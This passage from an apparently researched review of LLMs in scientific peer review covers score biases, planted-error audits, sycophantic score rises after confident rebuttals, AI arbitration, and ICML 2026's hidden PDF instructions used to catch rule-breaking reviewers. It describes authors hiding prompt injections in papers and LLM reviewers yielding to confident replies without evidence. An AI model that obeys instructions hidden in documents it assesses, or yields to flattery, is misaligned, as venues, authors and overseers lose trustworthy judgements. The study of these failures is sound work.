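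A bias against such papers would be especially harmful in alignment research, much of which reports failures. A study might show that a model trained to refuse dangerous requests still complies with some, that a monitor misses sabotage, or that an interpretability method gives a convincing but false explanation. Developers need to know about these failures before they rely on a safeguard. If LLM reviewers gave these studies lower scores, the literature would make safeguards look more reliable than they are, and authors could raise their scores by playing down their findings.

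*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) offers a possible but untested explanation for such a bias. More than 85% of published results are positive, so a model trained on the literature may be poor at recognizing failure. The explanation might also apply to people, since human reviewers helped select that literature.

The original evidence for the bias is weak. No more than five papers failed every round. Their real ICLR reviewers had given them about 5 out of 10, which is closer to the average for the rejected papers in the sample (4.7) than for the accepted ones (6.5). Only one was accepted, so the LLM reviewer may have been right about most of them. The list of words is also very broad and includes "gap", "challenging", "unclear" and "sparsity", which often appear in papers that have nothing to do with risk. Li and colleagues drew their papers from ten topics, which did not include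 alignment.

Human-written abstracts with more of the listed words were more positive in overall tone, which also counts against Li and colleagues' suggestion that LLM reviewers dislike a negative treatment of these subjects. The researchers describe the word count as a broad check of patterns, not a test of what caused the scores.

A revised version of their article provides better evidence, using GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro as reviewers. These newer models showed a smaller preference for LLM-written papers, but they still scored risk-oriented papers lower than matched controls. Matching makes it less likely that other differences between the papers explain the gap. A stronger test would give human and model reviewers two versions of the same study, one with a successful outcome and one with a failed outcome. That would show whether the bias exists and whether replacing people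 with models makes it worse.

### The case for LLM reviewers

The best evidence for LLM review comes from tests in which reviewers look for planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) put 357 errors into 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from typos and wrong signs in equations to citations that reversed the cited work's conclusion. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 81% of the errors in the machine learning papers. Most of the twelve systems tested had false positive rates below 10%. Human reviewers in the 1998 experiment found only a quarter of the planted weaknesses, but those were flaws of design and analysis, so the two results are not directly comparable.

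Performance depended heavily on the model and the instructions. The table gives the share of errors that three models found in the astrophysics papers.

| Model | One-sentence request | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

A human reviewer who gave Gemini one of these papers with a short prompt would have missed nearly nine in ten of the errors. Differences this large may help explain why other studies report much less favourable results. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that LLM reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not received.

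The planted errors are also easier to find than invented results. Each is in a particular place and usually conflicts with something else, such as a number in a table or the content of a cited paper, whereas an invented study can be consistent throughout. GPT-5.5's score of 81% therefore does not show that it would have rejected the papers in *BadScientist*. That experiment used three LLM reviewers, all from the spring of 2025, and is worth repeating with current models and human reviewers.

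Another defence is that human review is unreliable too. Baumann and colleagues accept this, and cite a NeurIPS 2021 experiment in which about half of the accepted papers would have had a different outcome with different reviewers. They argue that human reviewers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when an area chair combines their reviews, while models trained on similar data tend to make the same ones. A trick that misleads one model may then mislead others, and work on every paper they review. They conclude that no system should automate reviewing unless it preserves diversity of opinion and resists manipulation.

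Their evidence on diversity is mixed. Scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude had a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.18 for pairs of human reviewers across ICLR 2026. But two reviewers can agree because both are judging well. In the small sample of 60 papers, GPT-5.1 predicted an individual human reviewer's score at least as well as another human did, with a correlation of 0.26 compared with 0.14 between humans.

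Baumann and colleagues also compared how well human and AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026 predicted the final decisions. They used 8,015 papers that had at least one review of each kind, as labeled by Pangram. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 80% and 75%. Area chairs had read these reviews before deciding, so the gap may partly reflect which reviews they trusted.

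The evidence that authors can game LLM reviewers is stronger. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) argues that models should help reviewers verify papers and find errors, but reports that review systems, including its own, often failed under deliberate manipulation.

Baumann and colleagues argue that the prospect of better models doesn't justify using systems that fail today, and that even a reliable system would leave open who is accountable for its decisions. Before a venue deploys an AI reviewer, they want it to test the system against manipulation, show that false positives are acceptably rare, and publish the prompts and model versions. They cite error-detection tools with false positive rates as high as 35%. Most of the systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested had much lower rates, which weakens this objection to error checking. But their benchmark didn't cover judgements of a paper's significance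 or novelty, so it gives little support for letting a model set the score.

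## Rebuttals: do reviewers yield to confident or flattering replies?

Most experiments on LLM reviewers end once the model has scored the paper. At a conference, a rebuttal can still change that score, and a rise from 5 to 6 may get a borderline paper accepted. Critics worry about two different problems at this stage, both called flattery. One is that an author may send a model-written rebuttal that thanks the reviewer, agrees with every comment and promises to fix everything in the final version. The other is that an LLM reviewer may drop a sound criticism because the author contradicted it.

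A polite machine-written reply may persuade a human reviewer, and an LLM reviewer may back down after a blunt reply from a person. Nearly all the experimental evidence is about LLM reviewers backing down.

### Why a model backs down

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with the person addressing it. It comes partly from training. Developers ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree even when they are wrong.

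*When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Fanous and colleagues challenged models' answers. The models were sycophantic in 58% of cases, but they abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 15% of cases. A reviewer should give way when the author is right, so the number of changed scores doesn't by itself show that a reviewer is too compliant.

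### Four ways to move a score

Wang and colleagues took 100 submissions to ICLR 2025: 25 rejected papers and 25 from each of the three tiers of accepted papers. After removing anything that identified the authors, they had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 score each paper from 0 to 10. They then changed one thing at a time and compared the scores.

The researchers tested prestige by adding a note to the model's instructions saying that the paper came from either a leading laboratory or a little-known team. They tested wording by rewriting the paper's main claims in cautious, neutral or bold language. In the rebuttal test, they answered the model's review with a confident reply that contained no new evidence. Finally, they gave the model a summary of related work that described the field as either flourishing or stagnant, to imitate a reviewing system that retrieves its background reading from a corrupted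 database.

| Change | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | +0.21 | +0.29 |
| Little-known team | −0.85 | −0.59 |
| Cautious wording | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Neutral wording | −0.03* | −0.07* |
| Bold wording | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Confident reply without evidence | +0.42 | +0.65 |
| Field described as flourishing | +0.16 | +0.03* |
| Field described as stagnant | −0.06* | −0.31 |

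*Not statistically significant.

The note about a little-known team had the largest effect on Gemini. But the researchers put it in the system prompt, where an operator normally tells a model how to do its job, and their sample note also mentions a sparse publication record, so a model could reasonably treat the note as something it was supposed to consider. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (Lu, 2026) tested a more natural cue. Four open-weight models scored the final versions of EMNLP 2025 papers with and without the authors' names and affiliations. Removing them raised the scores from three of the models by 0.04 to 0.08 points. Showing the models who wrote a paper thus had little effect, though they could still be biased towards prestige, because Lu did not separate famous authors from obscure ones.

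Wang and colleagues conclude from the wording test that LLM reviewers penalise caution without rewarding boldness. Gemini's scores fit this conclusion, but GPT-5.1 lowered its scores almost as much for bold wording as for cautious wording, so it may penalise any strong departure from the original tone. Of the two summaries of related work, only the favourable one significantly changed Gemini's scores. Only the unfavourable one significantly changed GPT-5.1's, and its effect was slightly larger than that of cautious wording.

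### A confident reply with no evidence

The rebuttal test produced the most consistent rise in scores. In the sample reply, the authors thank the reviewers for their insightful feedback, say they are confident in the correctness and significance of their work, and ask for higher scores. Because the reply combines flattery, confidence and a direct request, the test can't show which of them raised the scores.

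The main result is that 81% of papers received a higher score after the reply and none received a lower one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) first reported it in November 2025, in a version of the study with the same title and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the only reviewer. The journal version added GPT-5.1 and kept the 81% in its text, but one of its captions gives 89% across both models. The 81% is probably left over from the first version, as is a ratio in the discussion of prestige that matches only Gemini's numbers. If so, GPT-5.1 raised its score for about 97% of the papers.

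The second model makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of one company's training. The staged dialogue is a bigger weakness, because a program generated the authors' replies and Wang and colleagues describe no comparison with bland or good replies. If bland replies raised scores just as much, the cause would be the second request for a score, not the authors' confidence. A comparison with good replies would show whether the model scores them higher than empty ones. An LLM reviewer that adds half a point for an empty reply and two points for one that settles the objection is biased but could still be useful. If it added half a point for both, an area chair could learn nothing from the increase.

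Scores rose more after the empty reply than they did in Li and colleagues' simulation, where a model revised the rejected papers. The two experiments used different models and papers, but a higher LLM score after a rebuttal is still poor evidence that the paper has improved.

Scores rose about as much for the best papers as for the rejected ones. If every author sent such a reply, most scores would rise together and the ranking would change little, so the authors who gain are those who send one when others don't. Gemini's scores were also high before any reply, averaging 8.39 in the baseline for the related-work test. Wang and colleagues measured only scores, so their results don't show how many decisions the replies would have changed.

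### How people respond to rebuttals

Human reviewers also raise their scores far more often than they lower them. OpenReview normally shows only a reviewer's latest score, but Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) had saved the initial scores for ICLR 2024 and 2025. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* compares these with the final scores for about 73,000 reviews. Reviewers raised 17% of scores in 2024 and 23% in 2025, and lowered about 1% in each year. This makes the absence of lowered scores in the LLM experiment less surprising.

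To find out which replies were associated with higher scores, Kargaran and colleagues had GPT-4o label the authors' strategies in a sample of 4,000 papers. They then fitted a regression to predict whether each score would rise, fall or stay the same. A positive coefficient in the table means the feature was associated with a rise.

| Feature | Coefficient for a rise |
|---|---|
| Reviewer's own initial score | −1.01 |
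| Average initial score of the other reviewers | +0.55 |
| Clarification backed by evidence | +0.23 |
| Bare agreement or disagreement | +0.19 |
| Promise of future changes | +0.09 |
| Generic or vague defence | −0.29 |

Evidence went with higher scores, and vague defences with unchanged scores. But agreement or disagreement without an argument did almost as well as evidence. A reviewer who asked for a small correction may be satisfied with "agreed, we will fix it", so this result needn't mean that reviewers yield to empty replies. The category also combines concessions with flat contradictions. All of these findings are correlations, and the coefficients for strategies varied a good deal between repeated runs. The coefficient for promises was barely larger than its standard deviation.

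The strongest predictors were scores that the authors could do nothing about by the time they replied. A reviewer who had started low, on a paper that the others liked, was the most likely to move up. Kargaran and colleagues measured disagreement on a paper with n reviewers as the average difference between every pair of scores:

D = (1 / (n(n − 1)/2)) Σ |sᵢ − sⱼ|, summed over all pairs i < j.

For a paper with scores of 3, 5, 6 and 6, the differences between the six pairs of scores add up to 10, so the average difference, D, is 1.67. If the first reviewer moves from 3 to 5, D falls to 0.67. Across the conference, average disagreement fell by about 9% in 2025 and 10% in 2024. For papers chosen as talks, it fell by 48% in 2025 and 41% in 2024.

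Reviewers may have converged because the same rebuttal persuaded them or because they deferred to one another, and area chairs often encourage them to agree. Some score changes can't have had much to do with the authors' arguments. Many scores rose within an hour of the reviews' release, and by the study's figures about 470 rose in 2025 even though the authors had not replied to the review. Deference alone should have pulled high scores down as well as low scores up, but in 2025 about 17 scores rose for every one that fell. Either the rebuttals did persuade reviewers, or reviewers are more easily persuaded to raise a score than to lower one.

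Kargaran and colleagues estimate that about 20% of accepted papers benefited from higher scores after rebuttal. They ranked all papers by average score before and after the discussion, and nearly 20% of those in the top 30% before it were no longer there after it. In a conference of 1,000 papers, almost 60 of the top 300 would have been replaced. The 20% is only a rough guide to acceptances, because ICLR accepted just over 30% of papers in those years but area chairs do not simply accept the highest-scoring ones. It also includes score changes due to other reviewers' opinions. A survey of research tools, *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), describes rebuttal as decisive for about one in five borderline submissions at major venues. The survey lists this study, and if the figure comes from it, it is a misreading, since the estimate covers the top 30% of papers at one conference.

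Lu found more frequent changes at EMNLP 2025, where 29.7% of 3,006 reviews had a different overall score after rebuttal. Lu does not report how many scores rose. Most changes were half a point, and about two-thirds of those moved the review to a different recommendation tier. Roughly one review in six changed tier this way, so even small concessions could affect many decisions.

### Why 81% and 23% are not comparable

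Comparing the 81% with these figures is not enough to conclude that LLM reviewers give way three or four times as often as people. The table compares the ICLR data with the first version of the LLM experiment. The averages for raised scores and the shares in the last row are calculated from the published figures.

| | People, ICLR 2024 | People, ICLR 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores raised | 17% | 23% | 81% |
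| Average change, all scores | +0.28 | +0.37 | +0.42 |
| Average change, raised scores only | +1.72 | +1.70 | +0.51 |
| Reviewers who joined the discussion | 40% | 51% | 100% |
| Scores raised among those who joined | 35% | 40% | 81% |

The scoring scales differed. ICLR reviewers in those years could choose only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, so a reviewer whose opinion improved by half a point would usually have left the score unchanged. Gemini's scores rose by about half a point on average, which shows that it could make changes too small for ICLR reviewers to record. EMNLP allowed half-point changes, which may be one reason its reviewers changed their scores more often. Averaged across all scores, the change by human reviewers at ICLR 2025 was nearly as large as Gemini's.

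Half of the human reviewers in 2025 never joined the discussion, while the LLM had to produce a new score every time. The share who raised their scores is much higher among the human reviewers who did join, though those who had already decided to do so may have been more inclined to write. Many real authors' replies also contained evidence, unlike the replies to Gemini, so some of the human reviewers' increases were deserved.

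The human baseline also isn't purely human, because Sharma and colleagues found substantial LLM text in more than a quarter of ICLR 2025 reviews. Some of those reviewers may have shown the rebuttal to a model as well. ICLR 2026 would be hard to use as a comparison, because the conference froze the discussion and reset the scores after its security breach. A fair test would give the same empty, bland and well-supported replies to human and LLM reviewers who had criticised the same papers, and have both groups score on the same scale.

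### Rebuttals written with models

No one seems to have published a count of how many authors write rebuttals with LLMs, or an experiment on how such rebuttals affect human reviewers. The counts of AI text at ICLR covered papers and reviews. ICLR's rebuttals are also public, so they could be counted in a similar way, though the result would again show only whether a person or an LLM wrote the sentences.

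Most research on the subject is about building tools. *Paper2Rebuttal* (2026) warns that models which write a reply directly often fabricate experimental results or commit the authors to unverified claims. Its alternative, RebuttalAgent, breaks the review into separate concerns, gathers evidence for each from the paper and outside sources, and then plans a response. The author can check the work at several points before the program drafts the reply.

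*Defend* (2026), which presents another tool, compared fully automatic replies with a version in which the author steps in when a draft needs correction. According to *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey of the field, even minimal guidance from the author made the replies more factually accurate and made them answer the criticism more precisely. This is unsurprising, since only the authors know which experiments they ran. An unguided model asked about a missing control experiment can only concede the point, answer vaguely or make something up.

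None of this shows whether courtesy sways human reviewers. The ICLR regression gives conflicting hints. Flattering replies typically agree with the reviewer, which was associated with higher scores, but they are also often vague, which was not. Invented results are a more serious danger than excessive thanks, because reviewers rarely have time to check new experiments during a discussion of a week or two, and a fabricated table looks just like evidence that should change their minds.

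### An AI as arbitrator

Allen-Zhu and Xu proposed in 2025 that authors and reviewers should try to convince an AI arbitrator instead of each other. The Alignment journal, a new journal, describes their proposal, called DOGE, in a post about its own plans. The proposal rests on a ranking of tasks by difficulty, with writing a paper the hardest, followed by reviewing it, checking someone else's review, and judging a dispute in which both sides have set out their arguments. Allen-Zhu and Xu argue that leading models can already judge such disputes reliably and are close to being able to check reviews. They tried the idea on a real rejection from ICLR 2025, but one case can't establish how reliable an arbitrator would be.

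The journal's editors compare the idea to IP = PSPACE, a result in complexity theory. Roughly, a checker with limited computing power can verify far more by questioning a powerful prover than researchers believe it could from a written proof alone. An arbitrator might likewise settle a dispute about a paper that it could not have reviewed by itself. But in the theorem, the checker follows a fixed procedure, with random questions that a dishonest prover can't anticipate, and the prover's tone has no effect. The rebuttal test gives reason to doubt that a language model would be unaffected by tone.

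That test does not refute the proposal, because Gemini and GPT-5.1 were defending their own reviews and nobody else argued for the criticism. An arbitrator would read arguments from both sides, and its tendencies to agree with each might offset each other. But it might instead side with whoever wrote last or wrote more. The author has more at stake and can have a model produce pages of argument, while the reviewer may not answer. If half the reviewers stay silent, as at ICLR 2025, the arbitrator will often face a confident author with nobody arguing the other side, much as the LLM reviewers did in the experiment.

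Wang and colleagues suggest recording how an LLM reviewer's score changes with each reply and calling in a person when the total change passes a threshold. They have not tested this, and their results show that the threshold would be hard to set. A threshold low enough to catch a typical rise of half a point would have sent most of the 100 papers to a person.

It would probably be safer to let the arbitrator rule on facts but not on scores. *PaperAnchor* (2026) changed five numbers in a paper so that they contradicted the rest of it. LLM reviewers quoted the wrong numbers in their reviews but took off less than 3.5 points out of 100. When the researchers deleted the experiments section and every table, Claude Opus lowered its score by about 6 points, Sonnet by about 2.5, and Haiku not at all. A model like these might correctly report that a table contradicts the text but still misjudge how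 much that should lower the score.

The journal's editors also expect arbitration to work better for factual disputes than for arguments about a paper's importance, which depend on experience that is hard to put into words. They are watching the proposal but have not adopted it, and note that a small journal could check an arbitrator's rulings by hand. Before relying on an arbitrator, a venue could test it on papers with planted errors, where the right answer is known. One side would point to the error and the other would deny it, sometimes confidently and sometimes politely. The venue would vary the order of the messages and keep the reviewer silent in half the cases. The arbitrator's ruling should change only when the author's side produces evidence.

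## ICML 2026: hidden watermarks to catch reviewers

At ICML 2026, a rule forbade nearly two-thirds of reviewers to use language models at all. To test whether they obeyed, the organisers hid a request in each paper that only a model was likely to follow, then searched the reviews for signs that one had followed it. They did not use an AI-text detector.

### A ban for some reviewers, limited help for others

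ICML banned LLMs from reviewing in 2025 and wrote two policies for 2026. Policy A forbids reviewers from using LLMs at any stage, except inadvertently through tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. Policy B lets reviewers use LLMs to understand the paper, explore related work and polish a finished review. Reviewers under Policy B may upload the paper only to a service that does not train on it and limits how long it keeps the data.

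Policy B reviewers may not ask a model to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or draft the review. ICML suggested that they ask the model about unfamiliar mathematics while reading, write down their own judgement elsewhere, and return to the model only to polish the wording.

*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes two surveys of past reviewers that shaped this design. The first went to 1,100 people, of whom 150 replied. Even its stricter option allowed some LLM use, and several respondents asked why it didn't offer a complete ban. ICML's chairs therefore sent a second survey, with a ban as one option, to 500 other reviewers and received 74 replies. About 40% of respondents strongly preferred the ban as reviewers, while 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. When asked as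 authors, about half would have required the ban for their own papers. With 74 replies, the last figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and the 85% who did not reply may have had different views.

The chairs hesitated before allowing reviewers to polish their reviews with a language model. About 70% of respondents said they were likely to use a model for polishing, and about 40% said that a ban on help with writing would hamper them. But once a conference allows polishing, it can no longer treat machine-like prose as evidence that a reviewer broke the rules.

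Authors could require Policy A for their paper, but any of them who also reviewed then had to be willing to follow it, so nobody could demand unaided reviews while refusing to write them. These papers went only to Policy A reviewers, and the other papers went to a mixture of reviewers from both policies. Each reviewer followed one policy for all their papers. Authors required Policy A for 29% of papers, well below the half that the survey suggested. Only 16% of reviewers preferred Policy A, but another 50% accepted either policy, so the organisers could assign 63% of reviewers to Policy A.

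The organisers told only the reviewer which policy applied, so an area chair who received a review that looked machine-written could not tell whether it broke a rule. *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* (Mao, 2026) describes this as confusing.

### The planned comparison

The organisers also assigned some papers and reviewers to a policy at random, to see whether the policy affected decisions. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), several of them organisers, published the results in September in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. They took the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed Policy B and moved a random tenth of them to Policy A.

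| | Moved to Policy A | Left under Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Reviews that Pangram rated human-written (sample) | 58.8% | 37.0% |

The policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions. Reviews of the papers left under Policy B were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated those reviews 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. That difference halved when the researchers adjusted for length. In an earlier NeurIPS experiment, evaluators preferred reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information, so the longer reviews under Policy B may not have been better.

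A second comparison had nearly the same result. The organisers randomly divided 1,920 reviewers who would accept either policy between the two, and Kim and colleagues found 940 papers that had reviews from both groups. The two groups' scores for the same paper differed by 0.002 points on average. Policy B reviews were again longer, but this time area chairs did not rate them higher.

Both comparisons test the effect of assigning a policy, not of using a model. Many Policy A reviewers used a model anyway, and many Policy B reviewers did not. The Pangram samples suggest that the share of reviews containing AI text differed by about 22 percentage points between the two groups of papers. If using a model raised a review's score by half a point, average scores would have differed by about 0.11 points, a difference the experiment was large enough to detect.

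The ICML comparison could have missed a smaller bias. Sharma and colleagues report that LLM-assisted reviews added 0.24 points to the scores of human-written papers at ICLR, equivalent to about 0.13 on ICML's shorter scale. With a 22-percentage-point difference in LLM use between the two policies, average scores would differ by about 0.03, too little to distinguish from chance. The ICML result therefore does not contradict the ICLR one, but it suggests that a conference's choice between these two policies would not change many decisions.

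### Why two phrases are enough

ICML hid a watermark in each PDF it sent to reviewers. The watermark was an instruction to include two particular phrases in the review. A person would not normally notice it, but an LLM would read it along with the paper. The organisers chose the two phrases at random for each paper from a list of about 170,000, and a program then searched each review for its paper's pair.

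The list contains 170,000 × 169,999 / 2 possible pairs, or about 14.4 billion. But a reviewer writes many phrases, and some may be on the list. If a review happens to contain m of the N phrases on the list, the chance that both of the paper's secret phrases are among them is

m(m − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

The chance of a false match is about 1 in 516 million for a review that contains eight phrases from the list. If all of the roughly 53,000 reviews by Policy A reviewers contained eight such phrases, the chance of even one false match among them would be about 1 in 10,000.

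A single secret phrase would have made false matches much more likely. If each review contained eight phrases from the list, the secret phrase would appear by chance in about one review in 21,000, so the organisers could have expected two or three false matches among the 53,000 reviews.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) gives 0.0001 as the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review. This is called the family-wise error rate. It is far stricter than a per-review false positive rate of 0.0001, which would produce about five false accusations in 53,000 reviews.

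### The guarantee behind the method

ICML adapted the method from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. The method's false positive rate depends only on the organisers' random choice of watermark. With an AI-text detector, the rate depends on how people write, so a reviewer whose natural style resembles a model's may trigger it repeatedly, and the rate can drift as people pick up habits from machine text.

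If a person writes a review without a model and it contains k phrases from a list W, the probability that the secret phrase is among them is k/|W|, where |W| is the number of phrases on the list. This is because the organisers chose the secret phrase at random, without reference to the review, and it holds however odd or machine-like the reviewer's prose is. A review that contained the entire list would always match, so the method does not flag any review with more than a set number of listed phrases.

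For a whole conference, the probabilities add up. Let Xᵢⱼ be 1 if review i contains phrase j and 0 otherwise. Then

probability of any false flag ≤ Σ Xᵢⱼ / |W|.

Before looking at which phrases they assigned, the organisers count how often listed phrases appear across all the reviews. If the total is too high for the error rate they want, they set aside some common phrases or some reviews until the total is low enough. A review they set aside cannot lead to an accusation.

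Rao and colleagues tested this with a list of 109,989 invented citations, each made of a surname and a year. The 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021, which predate ChatGPT, contained about 320 matches with the list. If the conference's organisers had used the method, the chance of even one false accusation would have been at most 320/109,989, or 0.3%.

The researchers then added 100 machine-written reviews that carried the watermark. With the family-wise error rate limited to 1%, the method caught all 100. With a limit of 0.1%, they had to set aside 22 citations, and the method caught 92 of the reviews. It flagged no other reviews in either test, and a repeat with 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024 gave the same results. The published tests used one secret phrase per review, while ICML used two.

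The guarantee holds only if the secret phrases do not influence human reviewers. But a reviewer might notice the hidden text and quote it in the review to warn the area chair, so a person at ICML read every flagged review to check for this.

### 795 reviews and 497 papers

In March 2026, ICML announced that it had found both phrases in 795 reviews by 506 Policy A reviewers. It deleted those reviews. For 51 of the reviewers, more than half of their reviews contained the phrases. ICML deleted all the reviews by these 51 reviewers and removed the reviewers from the pool.

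Unless exempt, every ICML submission must nominate one of its authors as a reciprocal reviewer. Of the 506 people, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under review, and ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers that had nominated them, about 2% of all submissions. The other 108 had their reviews removed, but no papers were desk-rejected because of them. An earlier version of the announcement gave the number of reciprocal reviewers as 506.

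A match proves that someone gave the paper to a model and that some of the model's output ended up in the review. These reviewers had agreed not to use an LLM, so a match also proves that they broke their promise. Agarwal and colleagues said explicitly that they were not judging the reviews' quality or the reviewers' intentions. A reviewer who formed a sound opinion and only had a model write it up would still have broken Policy A.

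The 795 reviews are about 1.5% of those written under Policy A, and the true number of violations was certainly higher. In the organisers' tests before the deadline, most leading models followed the hidden request more than 80% of the time, but not always. The method also catches only reviewers who give a model the PDF and copy its answer. A reviewer who asked a model about a theorem and then wrote the review alone would have broken Policy A undetected.

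Kim and colleagues estimated in two other ways how many reviewers broke the rule without being caught. In an anonymous survey after the conference, which excluded everyone the watermark had caught, 165 of 732 Policy A reviewers (22.5%) said they had used an LLM. If the respondents were typical, about 2,400 more reviewers broke the rule, and ICML caught fewer than one in five offenders. Only a small share of reviewers replied, and those with awards for good reviewing were overrepresented, but weighting the answers to correct for this barely changed the figure.

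Pangram gives a higher estimate, rating only 52% of a sample of reviews for Policy A papers as human-written. The use of permitted grammar checkers may explain some of the other ratings, so this is weaker evidence of broken promises than reviewers' own admissions.

Some reviewers also broke the rules of Policy B. Of the 425 Policy B reviewers surveyed, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use, most often asking a model to brainstorm feedback or questions. In addition, 41% had a model check the paper's technical correctness, which the written rules did not cover. Reviewers who thought they might have broken the rules often blamed their workload or said they did not know what was allowed. ICML had aimed to assign five or six papers per reviewer and did not allow reduced loads.

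### Objections to the penalties

ICML rejected the 497 papers without finding anything wrong with the research, because their authors had used AI to review other people's work. If they were typical submissions, about 130 would otherwise have been accepted. The news site Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* opens by reporting that the conference had revealed "that the authors used AI", which could suggest that AI wrote the papers.

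The organisers replied that these reviewers had explicitly agreed to the rule, and that they had not made anyone who strongly preferred Policy B follow Policy A. They argued that the reviewing system depends on trust and that a conference has to act when people break it. They also did not impose the harshest penalty. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to reject every paper by an author who violates the LLM policy, including papers that nominated somebody else as their reciprocal reviewer.

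The case for punishing co-authors is weaker. Before the deadline, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warned in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that a reviewer who neglected their duties could lose all their papers. They also urged group leaders to work closely with their co-authors, because ICML could reject all of a leader's papers over abuse in one, even if the leader knew nothing about it. Co-authors can follow that advice by reading a paper before they submit it, but they cannot supervise a confidential review, and ICML did not tell them which policy their colleague had to follow. They did choose whom to nominate, though, and the rejections give them a reason to choose someone reliable next time.

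Other critics dislike the concealment. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports the reaction to a similar method that NeurIPS 2026 adopted. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, wrote that such a trap "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Sara Atito of the University of Surrey called it a poor mechanism that might filter out some bad reviews but would not address the larger problems of peer review.

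Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and helped invent the method, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of copy-pasted reviews, though he is not a neutral judge of that support. The chairs had said in December 2025 that they planned to use automated tools to detect LLM use, and the watermark was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. The organisers still caught 506 people, which suggests that many reviewers were too careless or too rushed to follow the news.

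The concealment also briefly harmed at least one author at NeurIPS. Auer noticed the hidden text in a paper, assumed its authors had put it there to cheat, and at first rejected the paper. After finding similar text in a second paper, Auer withdrew the complaint. The NeurIPS committee told reviewers who reported the text not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who marked a paper down without reporting it would not have received that message.

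Penalties that apply only to Policy A may also drive reviewers away from it. Briefly's *Major conference catches illicit AI use*, a summary of a *Nature* report, quotes a critic who predicts that reviewers will avoid any option that bans AI. ICML reviewers would have had good reason to avoid Policy A. The watermark test matched about 2.9% of the 34,000 reviews written under Policy B, nearly twice the rate under Policy A, but ICML penalized none of those reviewers. It could not fairly have penalized them on this evidence alone, because Policy B let them give the paper to a model and have it polish their text.

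### Authors who hide instructions

Authors can use the same technique, called prompt injection, to ask a model for a favourable review. It works because models do not reliably distinguish the text they should assess from instructions they should follow. The Transmitter reports that researchers have already been caught trying it, and Rao and colleagues warned about it when they published the watermark method.

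The organisers used hidden text to request two harmless phrases that did not affect the score, whereas authors use it to try to change the verdict. ICML forbids any attempt at prompt injection, whether or not it works. It may reject every paper by the authors involved, even if some did not know about the hidden text. As with the reciprocal reviewers, this can punish innocent people, but here the co-authors could at least have inspected the file before submitting it.

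A ban on LLM reviewing protects against instructions hidden in papers only as far as reviewers obey it. Policy B reviewers are exposed to them even when they follow every rule, because a paper they ask a model to explain may contain an instruction to praise it. A few reviewers told Kim and colleagues that they had used an LLM to look for hidden instructions in papers they were reviewing.

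## NeurIPS 2026: an AI-text detector as grounds for rejection

Unlike ICML, the position paper track at NeurIPS 2026 relied on an AI-text detector, Pangram, and its chairs used it against authors. A high Pangram score was the main evidence against each of the 178 papers they rejected. Position papers argue for a view and need not report new experiments. Alignment researchers also write them, such as the call for auditable interpretability experiments.

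### One conference, two rules

In its call for position papers, NeurIPS (2026) allowed authors to use AI in their research but required people to write the paper itself, with AI limited to copy-editing and other minor changes. At submission, authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed this rule. Anyone who broke it risked losing every paper they had in the track.

The main track's rules were much looser. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) welcomed any writing tool and held authors responsible for all the text, figures and references. Authors did not have to mention help with editing. The main track therefore allowed a paper that a model wrote and its authors carefully checked, while the position track forbade it. Authors could not move a paper between the tracks.

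The chairs gave their reasons when NeurIPS announced the rejections on 2 June. They wrote that AI-generated prose is often slick but can depart from what its authors meant. If the authors don't check it, the reviewers have to, even though they had no part in the work. The chairs accepted that some authors check every line and use a model only to rephrase their ideas. But a reviewer cannot tell from the manuscript whether the authors did this, and the chairs saw little benefit to readers in having AI write an argumentative paper.

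They also had little reviewing effort to waste. In March, NeurIPS (2026) had said that around 35% of the track's reviewers had been unresponsive the year before. This delayed decisions, so some authors missed deadlines for submitting their rejected papers elsewhere.

### Comparison with other venues

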